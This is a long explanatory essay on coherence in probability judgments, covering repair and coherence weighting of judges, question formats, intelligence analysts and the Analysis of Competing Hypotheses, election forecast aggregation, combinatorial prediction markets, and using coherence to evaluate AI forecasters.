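A judge can mislead the panel without being certain. Suppose Greta thinks the first man on the Moon was probably Aldrin, and Paul thinks it was probably Armstrong. Greta's answers are coherent because her probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin, 0.1 and 0.9, add up to her answer of 1.0 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". Paul's probabilities for the two men add up to 1.1, which is 0.3 more than his answer for "Armstrong or Aldrin", so his ι is 0.173. The table uses the exponential function with β = 10.

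| | Armstrong | Aldrin | Armstrong or Aldrin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Paul, original answers | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | – |
| Paul, repaired answers | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | – |
| Average with coherence weights | 0.205 | 0.78 | 0.985 | – |

The panel is almost evenly split between the two men with equal weights but fairly confident of the wrong one with coherence weights, which raise its average Brier score from 0.185 to 0.413. Paul's own repaired answers would have scored 0.02. Raising the equal-weight average for Armstrong above 50% would take one more judge with exactly Paul's answers, while raising the coherence-weighted average above 50% would take seven.

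Collins and colleagues suggest asking judges the same question more than once, because people who know the answer or understand the rules should give the same response each time. This would help identify people whose numbers added up by luck. It would not expose someone who answers 50% out of habit, or someone like Greta who believes it was Aldrin, because both would repeat themselves. Letting judges skip questions might remove some of the 50% answers, and Collins and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which giving people this choice made the group's judgments more accurate. But Greta would have no reason to skip, since she thinks she knows the answer.

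## Should questions be asked so that incoherence cannot arise?

Repair and weighting are both applied after judges have answered. An organizer can also change the questions so that judges contradict themselves less often, or cannot do so at all. Some of these changes make the answers more accurate. But if every judge is coherent, they all get the same coherence weight, and the organizer can no longer use coherence to identify the judges who know more.

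### Forcing answers to add up

The most direct method is to have judges divide 100% among exclusive possibilities. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people answering questions with help from an AI assistant, participants divided a bar into a green part and a blue part to show how likely they thought answers A and B were. The Turtle Island experiments used a slider with the same effect. Collins and colleagues describe how setting the share of Bayosians to 20% changed the share of Freqosians to 80%.

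Answers that are forced to be coherent can be less accurate than incoherent ones. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, used problems like this one: two groups are the same size, and 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B smoke. How likely is a smoker to belong to each group? The probability for Group A is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.02), or about 0.95. A common mistake, the inverse fallacy, is to answer with the smoking rates, 0.42 and 0.02.

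| | Group A | Group B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Separate answers with the inverse fallacy | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| The same answers after repair | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Slider set to 0.42 for Group A | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The dominance theorem guarantees an improvement if the answers are replaced with the nearest coherent ones, but the slider may not produce those. Here it keeps the bad answer and replaces the good one. A judge who sees 58% appear next to Group B might notice the mistake, but the slider will accept the answer either way.

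Requiring probabilities to add up to 100% can also hide how little a judge knows. According to Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count*, people often judge conditional probabilities by dividing the possibilities into equal cases, crossing out those the evidence excludes and counting the rest. A detective who did this with three suspects, one of whom has an alibi, would give each of the other two a 50% chance of being guilty. These answers add up to 100% even if the detective has not looked at any other evidence.

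Making the probabilities within each question sum to one does not prevent contradictions between questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives an example from Jev, an AI system that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Jev had to sort a piece of text into one of 50 narrow categories, which are grouped into six broad ones. Its answers to each question were scaled to sum to one, but it gave 0.83 to the narrow category "distance" and only 0.71 to "numeric", the broad category that contains it. A second system gave "distance" 0.0001 when asked directly, while its answers to the other questions implied 0.95.

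### Deriving probabilities from ratios

In *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons* (Por and Budescu, 2017), judges compare two outcomes at a time and say which is more likely and by how much, instead of stating probabilities.

Suppose a judge thinks that a football team is twice as likely to win as to draw, three times as likely to draw as to lose, and four times as likely to win as to lose. Each ratio in the table shows how many times as likely the row's outcome is as the column's. The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three ratios. Dividing a row's mean by the sum of the three means, 3.58, gives the probability of that row's outcome.

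| | Win | Draw | Loss | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Draw | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Loss | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The probabilities add up to one by construction, but the judge is still inconsistent. If a win is twice as likely as a draw and a draw three times as likely as a loss, a win should be six times as likely as a loss, not four. The geometric means spread this discrepancy over all three comparisons, much as CAP spreads a gap over several answers. An organizer could also use the size of the discrepancy to weight the judge. Inconsistency is therefore easier to see with ratio questions than with answers forced to add up to a fixed total.

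In their first study, Por and Budescu asked people about combinations of real events, such as a sunny day on which the stock market rises. In the second, people first learned how often pairs of imaginary events occurred. In both studies, probabilities derived from ratios were significantly more accurate than direct estimates. In *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, Por (2013) found an advantage for ratios among people less comfortable with numbers. Participants in that study went back to check their direct answers more often than their ratios, but this did not make the direct answers more accurate.

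The method also works for quantities such as tomorrow's temperature if the organizer divides the scale into ranges and asks judges to compare them. Fan (2019) found in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions* that the resulting estimates were more accurate than direct ones and depended less on where the divisions fell. This would help with the partition effects that Fox and Rottenstreich found in their weather questions.

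Ratios also have weaknesses. No finite ratio can express certainty, so a judge who knows that Armstrong was first on the Moon cannot say how many times as likely he was as Aldrin. People may also take their idea of a large ratio from the instructions. In *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, when the largest ratio mentioned to participants was 64, the most common answer for the prestige of a physician relative to a trash collector was also 64. If probability ratios are as easy to influence, the effect could be large. Ratios of 2, 3 and 6 give probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the examples in the instructions led the same judge to answer 4, 9 and 36, the probabilities would be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Both sets of ratios are consistent, so a coherence check would not reveal the difference.

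### Ratios, repair and weighting in one experiment

Yuyu Fan, Budescu, Mandel and Mark Himmelstein studied question format and coherence weighting together in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. Their experiment used direct and ratio questions about future events and about events with known distributions. They then repaired the answers and tried several kinds of coherence weights.

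Repair improved accuracy in every case, as one would expect from the dominance theorem if accuracy means squared error. Weighting could improve the results further, but the gain varied with the question format and the weighting method. An organizer should therefore choose the format and the weights together, since the best weights for direct answers may not be the best for ratios.

Judges were about equally overconfident with both formats. Ratio questions may improve accuracy in other ways, but this result gives no reason to expect them to correct overconfidence.

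### Naming both alternatives

A smaller change is to mention the alternative in the question. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, asked 40 students to imagine they were military analysts investigating an outbreak of disease. Before each judgment, the students saw 20 patient records, one at a time, showing whether the patient had a certain virus and whether they were ill. Half the students then judged how likely the illness was "to be present rather than absent", given that the virus was present or absent. For the other half, the question left out "rather than absent". Other questions were about the illness being absent.

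The probabilities for illness and no illness should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 89.1% with the short wording and 95.9% with the long one. This effect of wording may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the probabilities of complements add up to 100%. Mandel had noticed in 2005 that the studies in which they did tended to name both alternatives. But even the long wording left a gap, and with 20 students in each group, the difference between the wordings was only just statistically significant.

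The students also rated how important each kind of record was for answering the question. Those who saw the short wording gave less importance to records that counted against the outcome it named. Naming both outcomes reduced this imbalance from 1.37 to 0.52 points, with ratings totaling 10. In a statistical analysis, the imbalance accounted for the effect of the wording on the probabilities.

Williams and Mandel report that the longer wording improved accuracy as well as coherence, but on their measure the gain in accuracy follows from the gain in coherence. If two complementary answers add up to 89.1%, they must be too low by about 5.4 points on average, whatever the true probabilities are. Repair would add about 5.4 points to each and remove the average bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the longer wording is better than the shorter wording followed by repair. The longer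 wording is most useful when the organizer asks only one of the two questions, because the organizer can't repair a single answer.

The longer wording might also make some answers worse. The students gave probabilities that were too low for likely events and too high for events that never happened, and the longer wording tended to raise their answers. When the true probability was 0% or 20%, this seemed to move their answers further from the truth, although the differences were not statistically significant.

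Asking related questions together also reduces incoherence. Williams and Mandel cite Mandel's 2005 finding that the sum of complementary answers was closer to 100% when people gave them near each other. They take this as a sign that many people understand that the answers should add up to 100% but fail to apply the rule without a reminder.

### Teaching people to draw frequency trees

For problems like the one about smokers, people can learn to replace percentages with numbers of people. If each group has 100 people, they can draw a tree with one branch for each group and split each branch into smokers and nonsmokers. Group A has 42 smokers and Group B has 2, so 42 of the 44 smokers, or about 95%, are in Group A.

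Mandel taught this method to 43 trainee intelligence analysts at a Canadian military school. They answered eight problems before a short lesson and eight matched problems immediately afterward. In each problem, they gave a probability for Group A and one for Group B, then chose the group they thought the person belonged to.

Before the lesson, the two probabilities added up to 0.91 on average, and afterward to 0.99. The improvement came from the problems in which the inverse fallacy gives a total below one, where the average total rose from 0.83 to 0.95. On the other problems, the average total was close to one before and after the lesson. The share of analysts who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

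Totals alone are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the lesson also told the analysts that the two answers should add up to 100%. An analyst who learned only that could answer 42% and 58% to the smoking problem and still be 53 points off. But the analysts' errors also shrank, mostly on the more likely group, where they had been largest. Repair cannot fully achieve this. In the smoking problem, it moves the probability for Group A from 42% to 70%, while a correct tree gives 95%.

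Mandel had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, so practice on the first eight problems may explain some of the gain. The experiment also could not show how long the gain lasted. Mandel cites earlier experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which people taught to use frequencies did as well five weeks or three months later as they had right after training, while people taught the formula did worse by the end.

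### What prevention takes away

Repair can make any set of answers coherent afterward, so a question designed to prevent incoherence should also lead judges to use their evidence better. Whether that benefit is worth losing some of the differences between judges depends on what the judges lack.

Suppose four members of a panel of ten know that Armstrong was the first man on the Moon. When the related questions are far apart, the other six give 0.5 to Armstrong, 0.4 to Aldrin and 0.6 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". Repair changes these answers to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and their ι is 0.173. Now suppose the same six instead have to divide a bar among Armstrong, Aldrin and someone else, and give 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which match the repaired answers. The table shows the panel's probability for Armstrong, using exponential weights with β = 10.

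| How the panel answers | Equal weights | Coherence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, then repair | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Bar that must add up to 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The bar would do as well as the separate questions only if it raised the six judges' own probability for Armstrong from 0.40 to 0.79, which the rules of probability could not require. But the bar is safer if the four confident judges are wrong. If they were certain that it was Aldrin, the panel's probability for Armstrong would be 0.24 with equal weights and only 0.08 with coherence weights.

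Judges of the smoking problem have all the information they need, so a lesson can teach them to find the correct answer. If four members of a panel already knew how to solve it and the other six committed the inverse fallacy, the same weights would also bring the panel to about 0.95. But if nobody knew how, there would be no better judges to favor, and repair would leave the panel at 0.70.

Collins and colleagues give similar advice. They recommend making the questions as easy as possible when accuracy depends on reasoning correctly from information that everyone has. When accuracy depends on knowing facts, they suggest keeping related questions apart so that differences in incoherence can "flourish".

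The second half of this advice is based on two small experiments, in which weighting helped more when related general-knowledge questions were far apart. The first half is mostly an argument, because Collins and colleagues did not compare weighting on easy and hard versions of the Turtle Island questions. They also assume that an easier format doesn't affect people who don't understand the rules, but Mandel's lesson helped the weakest analysts most. Excluding analysts who had mostly answered 50%, the range of individual analysts' average totals shrank from 0.88 to 0.26 after the lesson. A good lesson can therefore reduce the differences that weighting uses, although it also reduces the need for weighting.

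Forecasting a ceasefire requires both knowledge and reasoning, so neither half of the advice is enough to decide how to ask about it. One compromise is to measure coherence separately, with a test such as Ho and colleagues' Coherence Forecasting Scale, and then ask for the forecasts as clearly as possible. This keeps some information about who reasons well, but it is less useful for finding out who knows about this war. Coherence weights based on other questions have also generally helped less than weights based on the question itself.

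A "don't know" option suits both kinds of task. Mandel cites an earlier experiment in which people answered 50% far less often when they had this option.

### The cost of extra questions

Coherence weighting requires at least one extra answer per question. Collins and colleagues compare this to the burden of asking judges for a range around each estimate, or for a prediction of what other people will say. The version Olson and Karvetski tested requires two extra answers per question, so a survey of 20 questions grows to 60. Keeping related questions apart works only if there are enough other questions to put between them.

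Asking a judge for the ratio between every pair of n outcomes takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 3 for three outcomes but 45 for ten. An organizer could derive all ten probabilities from nine comparisons, for example by comparing each of the other outcomes with the first. But those nine ratios could not contradict one another, so there would be nothing to repair and no way to measure the judge's consistency. By contrast, naming both alternatives in a question makes it longer but adds no questions.

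### Checking answers as they arrive

Software can check probabilities as soon as someone enters them. *Probability Contracts* (2026) describes a system for testing AI models. The system first checks that an answer covers the right options, contains no negative numbers and has the correct total. It then scores coherence between related questions, using only the answers that pass. A survey for people could work the same way, rejecting typing errors immediately but accepting and recording contradictions between questions.

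A program that warned people about every contradiction would tend to warn judges less often when their answers are extreme. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for the probabilities of a statement and its denial to add up to anything other than one. If the program warned judges whenever the total was off by more than five points, a judge who answered 60% and 50% would get a warning, but one who answered 98% and 1% would not, even if the statement were false.

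Lindley and colleagues suggested showing judges their inconsistencies and asking for corrections. An organizer could do this and still use coherence weights by calculating the weights from the first answers and using them to average the revised ones. None of the experiments above tested this combination. The organizer would probably have to wait until a judge had answered every question before pointing out any inconsistencies, because a judge who had already been shown a few would start checking whether later answers added up.

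## Do these methods work for intelligence analysts and in large forecasting efforts?

Repair and weighting suit intelligence agencies because analysts routinely judge the chances of related events, the truth may stay unknown for years, and an agency can often put the same question to several analysts. In 2018, Mandel and colleagues tried both methods on the judgments of 50 British analysts. The same experiment tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique that agencies already teach.

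### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favored explanation. Such structured techniques were optional for American analysts until after the September 11 attacks and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 law then required agencies to use them. A US government handbook describes ACH as highly effective when analysts have a lot of data, but cites no evidence for this.

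The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis about equally well and adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

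Ignoring the positive ratings can lead ACH to favor a hypothesis that almost nothing supports. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher. The rule may come from Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Few pieces of evidence could refute a claim like "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" so decisively.

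The ranking can also depend on how freely an analyst uses −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All three analysts rate each piece against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first rates each piece against B at −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third reserves −2 for overwhelming evidence and rates each piece against B at −1, for a total of −3, and so ranks B first.

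### Which tribe does the detainee belong to?

The 50 analysts had worked in intelligence for 14 months on average. Half had just learned ACH and had to use it. The other half were taking the same course but learned ACH only after the experiment, and they could approach the problem however they liked.

The problem concerned a detainee from Zuma, a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts read each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features were in each tribe. For example, 10% of the Acanda and 90% of the Conda were under 40. The detainee had six of the features, such as having a job and speaking Zimban, and lacked the other six, such as practicing a religion.

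The correct answer comes from multiplying each tribe's share of the population by the proportion of the tribe that matches the detainee on each feature, then rescaling the four products to add up to one. This assumes that the features are independent within each tribe, which the problem didn't state. The table shows the result, what the answer would be if the tribes were equally common, and a possible ACH score. The score counts −2 for each feature on which only 10% of a tribe matches the detainee and −1 where 25% match, and it treats more common matches as not inconsistent.

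| Tribe | Share of population | Answer if tribes were equally common | Correct answer | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

With this scoring, ACH can't separate the tribes unless the analyst discards some of the evidence. It also has no step for the tribes' shares of the population. These matter because the features fit the Acanda best, but the Acanda are so rare that the detainee is much more likely to be a Conda.

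The analysts gave a probability for each tribe, one after another on the same page, and then for "friendly" and "hostile". Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 1.54 on average without ACH and 1.77 with it. The probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to 0.98 and 0.95, close to the correct total of 1. Support theory and the noise model both predict that the total will be well above 1 for four cases but not for two. In the noise model, the totals for the tribes imply a d of about 0.27 without ACH and 0.39 with it.

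The average MAE was 0.21 without ACH and 0.26 with it. With only 25 analysts in each group, differences of this size in coherence and accuracy could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. The two groups were about equally bad even at ranking the tribes, which is what ACH is meant for.

ACH helped analysts recognize useful evidence. The analysts rated how useful each feature was, and Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with how much knowing the feature would improve the chance of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. But analysts who used ACH seem not to have used this insight when judging probabilities, since their ratings had almost no relation to the accuracy of their probabilities. Among the other analysts, those with better ratings also gave more accurate probabilities.

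### How much came from repair, averaging and weighting?

Mandel and colleagues used the coherent approximation principle (CAP) to adjust each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to one, and then averaged the adjusted probabilities across analysts. Together these steps reduced mean absolute error by 61%.

| Answers | MAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | – |
| Each analyst repaired | 0.15 | 35% |
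| Repaired, then averaged over all 50 analysts | 0.09 | 61% |

Repair contributed 0.08 of the total 0.14 fall in MAE, and averaging contributed 0.06. Averaging without repair would have reduced MAE much less, by about 30% at best. The analysts' average probabilities added up to about 1.65 instead of 1, so they were too high by about 0.16 each on average, and no average of the original answers could have had an MAE below that.

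Repair helped the ACH group about twice as much as the other group, relative to the spread of the analysts' errors. The ACH group's excessive totals accounted for 73% of its error, compared with 50% in the other group, and after repair the two groups were almost equally accurate. Rescaling the probabilities, instead of subtracting the same amount from each, would have lowered the average MAE after repair slightly further, to 0.13. Mandel and colleagues caution that one problem with a single set of correct answers can't show which kind of repair is better in general.

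Coherence weighting didn't help. Mandel and colleagues used the exponential function with β = 5, and the result was slightly worse than with equal weights. Other values of β didn't change the conclusion. The researchers suggest that weighting helps mainly by identifying judges who know more facts, which it couldn't do here because everyone had the same information. But the judges in the Turtle Island task also had all the information they needed, and weighting worked well there.

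A more likely explanation may be that few or none of the analysts could solve the problem. Turtle Island required only a single application of Bayes' theorem, but this problem required combining 12 features with the tribes' shares of the population. If nobody could do that, there were no good judges to give more weight to. The four questions also came one after another, so an analyst could be coherent just by remembering that the answers should add up to 100%, and even someone who gave every tribe 25% would have had full weight.

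The 61% figure also looks less impressive next to simple benchmarks. Giving every tribe a probability of 25% has an MAE of about 0.13, which is lower than the average analyst's even after repair. Using each tribe's share of the population as its probability has an MAE of about 0.10. This ignores all 12 features, yet it is about as accurate as the average of 50 analysts' repaired judgments.

Repair and averaging also make random answers more accurate. Mandel and colleagues generated random probabilities for the four tribes, and repair reduced their MAE from 0.33 to 0.21, or by 36%. Averaging reduced the error in the random answers about as much as it did for the analysts, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe. A large percentage reduction therefore doesn't show that a panel knows anything. The panel's ranking of the tribes is better evidence, because it moved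 steadily closer to the correct one as more analysts joined the average, while averages of random answers showed no such improvement.

An agency could get much of the benefit with three analysts instead of 50. Adding a second analyst made the average more accurate significantly more often than not, and so did adding a third. Adding a fourth or any later analyst made no statistically clear difference.

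### Follow-up experiments

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with a method based on Bayes' theorem that breaks the problem into smaller judgments. Neither method made people more accurate, and ACH made their judgments less coherent. Repairing incoherent judgments and averaging across people again produced large gains in accuracy.

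Participants judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Averages of their earlier judgments were more accurate than averages of their later ones, and the gap widened as the averages included more people. If ACH introduces an error that its users share, this pattern would be expected, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors. ACH users also tended to count two pieces of evidence separately even when one always came with the other. Pointing out the overlap more clearly strengthened this tendency.

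In a further analysis of the 50 British analysts, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) noted that ACH doesn't tell analysts how to revise what they believed before seeing the evidence. They found that the analysts who used ACH were less likely to take the tribes' shares of the population into account.

Defenders of ACH could object that real evidence doesn't arrive as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts, six cases with vaguer evidence. In each case, a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. One of these was described as "likely" or "highly likely" in a background check, and two informants each supported one side. Each informant had a rating from a scale that NATO uses, such as "completely reliable" or "reliability cannot be judged".

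These cases had no correct answer, so Karvetski and Mandel first asked participants what probability each phrase or rating suggested to them. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person should have concluded by their own lights. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 0.75 and expects the weaker informant to be right with a probability of 0.55 and the stronger one with a probability of 0.95. The background check and the weaker informant point to a street artist, and the stronger informant points to a gang member. The odds of a street artist are

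(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of about 0.16, leaving 0.84 for a gang member.

ACH made no significant difference to how far people were from these values. The probabilities people gave the two hypotheses added up to 1.13 on average when the combined evidence for the two sides was weakest, and to 1.21 when it was strongest. Neither support theory nor the noise model predicts that the probabilities of two hypotheses will add up to more than 1. People who used ACH were slightly less consistent between pairs of cases that had the same structure with the two sides swapped, although ACH was also supposed to make judgments more consistent. Their answers differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for people without ACH, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

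People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should not affect the result, but it moved the ACH scores about a third as much as a claim that was certain to be true.

Repair would have done little for these judgments, because most people's main error was giving answers too close to 50%. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but their rescaled answers were only 13 points away. Rescaling the answers so that they added up to one increased their average distance from the Bayesian values from 0.31 to 0.33. For example, if the participant above gives 0.70 to a gang member and 0.40 to a street artist, the average error is about 0.19. Rescaling changes the answers to 0.64 and 0.36 and raises the error to 0.20. Least-squares repair changes them to 0.65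 and 0.35 and leaves the error unchanged.

### What a fictional case can show

Researchers can calculate what an analyst should conclude in a fictional case, so one answer per analyst on the tribe problem was enough to show that most of them could not combine the evidence well. In real intelligence work, a good analyst can correctly give an event a 10% chance and still see it happen, so it takes many forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

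But the tribe problem gave analysts exact, truthful information (the detainee had taken a truth serum) and a complete list of hypotheses. A real list may leave out the true explanation. If the detainee could have come from a fifth tribe nobody had thought of, probabilities adding up to 0.9 for the four known tribes might be reasonable, and repair would wrongly raise them. Repair is guaranteed to improve accuracy only if the organizer knows how the events are logically related.

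Mandel and colleagues expect analysts to be even less coherent at work, where related judgments may be scattered across different reports. Repair would then have more to fix, and coherence might also be a better guide to an analyst's accuracy, as it was when students answered related questions far apart. A later study of analysts, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that about 68% gave probabilities that added up to too much, 24% gave probabilities that added up to too little, and only 8% were coherent. How much the gains would change in real work is unknown, because these experiments did not use analysts' own assessments.

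### Half a million forecasts of an election

In the largest test of coherence weighting, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, combined nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Each person gave about 30 estimates on average, and different people judged different events.

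They weighted each judge in two ways. One was an incoherence penalty, based on how far the judge's answers were from a coherent set. The other was based on consensus deviation, or how far the judge was from the rest of the panel. The weights go into the sum that CAP minimizes:

Σᵢ ωᵢ Σⱼ (pⱼ − yᵢⱼ)².

A judge with a small weight therefore gives way more when two judges' answers conflict. Suppose Ana gives a 0.5 chance that Barack Obama will win Florida, and Ben, who skipped that question, gives a 0.7 chance that Obama will win both Florida and Ohio. Winning both can't be more likely than winning Florida, so unweighted CAP moves both probabilities to 0.6. If Ben contradicted himself elsewhere and has a quarter of Ana's weight, the weighted version moves them to

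(1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7) / 1.25 = 0.54.

Wang and colleagues adapted Predd and colleagues' fast repair method to handle so many events. Adding weights hardly changed the running time. Both weighting schemes significantly improved accuracy over the same kind of repair without weights.

This data set is less informative than its size suggests, because all the estimates were about one election and results in different states tend to move together. If the most coherent judges also happened to lean toward Obama, who won, weighting by coherence would have looked good in 2008 and might have looked bad in a year when the other side won. Ruling this out would require data from more elections rather than more judges.

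*Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* tested two other changes to CAP on the same forecasts. One lets the organizer add fixed constraints that the repaired probabilities must satisfy. The other corrects for psychological bias in people's estimates, which ordinary repair only partly removes. Both changes made the combined forecasts more accurate than simple CAP.

### Tournaments and combinatorial markets

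In 2011, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began funding large forecasting tournaments through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation program. One research team identified the superforecasters, who reasoned better with probabilities in later tests. Another team, at George Mason University, ran a prediction market called DAGGRE. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. Charles Twardy, who worked on both markets, also co-authored the 2013 experiments on coherence weighting.

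In an ordinary prediction market, each question has its own price, which serves as a probability. Prices for related questions can contradict one another until someone makes a profit by trading on the difference. DAGGRE and SciCast were combinatorial markets, in which all prices come from a single probability distribution over combinations of outcomes, so they remain coherent even as trades change the distribution.

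Suppose a market gives peace talks a 0.4 chance of success. It gives a ceasefire a 0.7 chance of lasting if the talks succeed and 0.2 if they fail, so the ceasefire's overall chance of lasting is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. A trader who thinks the 0.7 is too low makes a trade that raises it to 0.9. Under the logarithmic rule that the economist Robin Hanson designed for such markets, the trader's gain or loss is a constant times ln(new probability / old probability) for the combination of talks and ceasefire outcomes that occurs. The table uses a constant of 100 points.

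| Talks | Ceasefire | Old probability | New probability | Trader's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Lasts | 0.28 | 0.36 | +25 |
| Succeed | Collapses | 0.12 | 0.04 | −110 |
| Fail | Lasts | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Fail | Collapses | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

The overall chance that the ceasefire lasts automatically rises to 0.48, and the chance that the talks succeed stays at 0.4. A trader who believes the 0.9 expects to gain about 12 points if the talks succeed. If they fail, the trader neither gains nor loses, so people can bet on what would follow from an event without betting on the event itself.

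Tracking every combination of answers becomes impractical with many questions, which is also why exact repair is so slow. The George Mason markets therefore used Bayesian networks, which record only the direct links between questions. If each of 30 questions depends directly only on the one before it, 59 probabilities can describe the whole distribution.

A combinatorial market keeps the panel's forecast coherent, but its prices don't show which traders are coherent. Good forecasters still have more influence, because traders who have won points have more to bet. Prices may be inaccurate if few people trade on a question.

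IARPA later funded a program called CREATE to develop software that helps groups reason together. One of its four academic teams built BARD, which *Individuals vs. BARD* describes as a system for creating Bayesian networks collaboratively. Once a group has chosen the network and its probabilities, all the probabilities calculated from it are coherent with each other.

### Are agencies and platforms using these methods?

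In 2018, Mandel and colleagues wrote that intelligence organizations rarely used repair or averaging. Agencies mostly had colleagues and managers review an analyst's draft. Public evidence doesn't show whether any agency has adopted repair or coherence weighting since then, and an agency that had might keep it secret. Forecasting companies also don't have to reveal how they combine forecasts. Karvetski's move to Good Judgment doesn't show that the company uses coherence weights.

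One obstacle is that intelligence agencies often express probabilities in words. UK analysts use a standard set of phrases called the Probability Yardstick, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Large contradictions can still be detected from phrases. If "likely" means 55% to 75%, two mutually exclusive explanations cannot both be likely. Smaller contradictions are harder to detect. If "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, an analyst might say that an attack is likely but that each of the two possible attackers is unlikely to carry it out. The probabilities for the two attackers could add up to anything from 50% to 70%, which may or may not match the analyst's probability for the attack. An organizer would need numbers to calculate a useful incoherence score.

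The US intelligence community has run a prediction market on a classified network, where its analysts make numerical forecasts. In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared this market with traditional intelligence reports. The reports rarely state numerical forecasts, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The average Brier score was 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports.

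Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that the study could not support this comparison. The five readers also gave their own forecasts, which scored 0.194 before they read the reports and 0.150 afterward, so they did about as well as the market without any crowd. Their estimates of what the reports implied also correlated with their own opinions (0.52), so the score of 0.252 may reflect those opinions more than the reports themselves.

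Mandel proposes giving the same questions to analysts who work in the usual way and to the market. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) similarly want agencies to run their own trials, because a method that wins an IARPA tournament may fail in practice. A trial of coherence weighting would also need several related questions on each topic, with the weights fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

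## Can coherence alone show which AI judge to trust?

Paleka and Sudhir ask how to evaluate AI forecasters once they outperform humans, especially on questions that take years to resolve. One proposal is to rank or weight AI judges by coherence. For example, a ministry that wants to know whether a ceasefire will last could ask five AI systems several related questions, then give the most weight to the system whose probabilities fit together best. Paleka and Sudhir have built 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, which users can already use to compare forecasters this way.

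The ministry could also treat a contradiction as a warning about particular answers, without concluding that one system is better than another. The evidence is stronger for this use than for ranking systems.

### How incoherent are language models?

Early language models broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, as Costello and Watts had done with people. The more the added probabilities in an expression outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further its average was from zero, as one would expect from both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but none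 was fully coherent.

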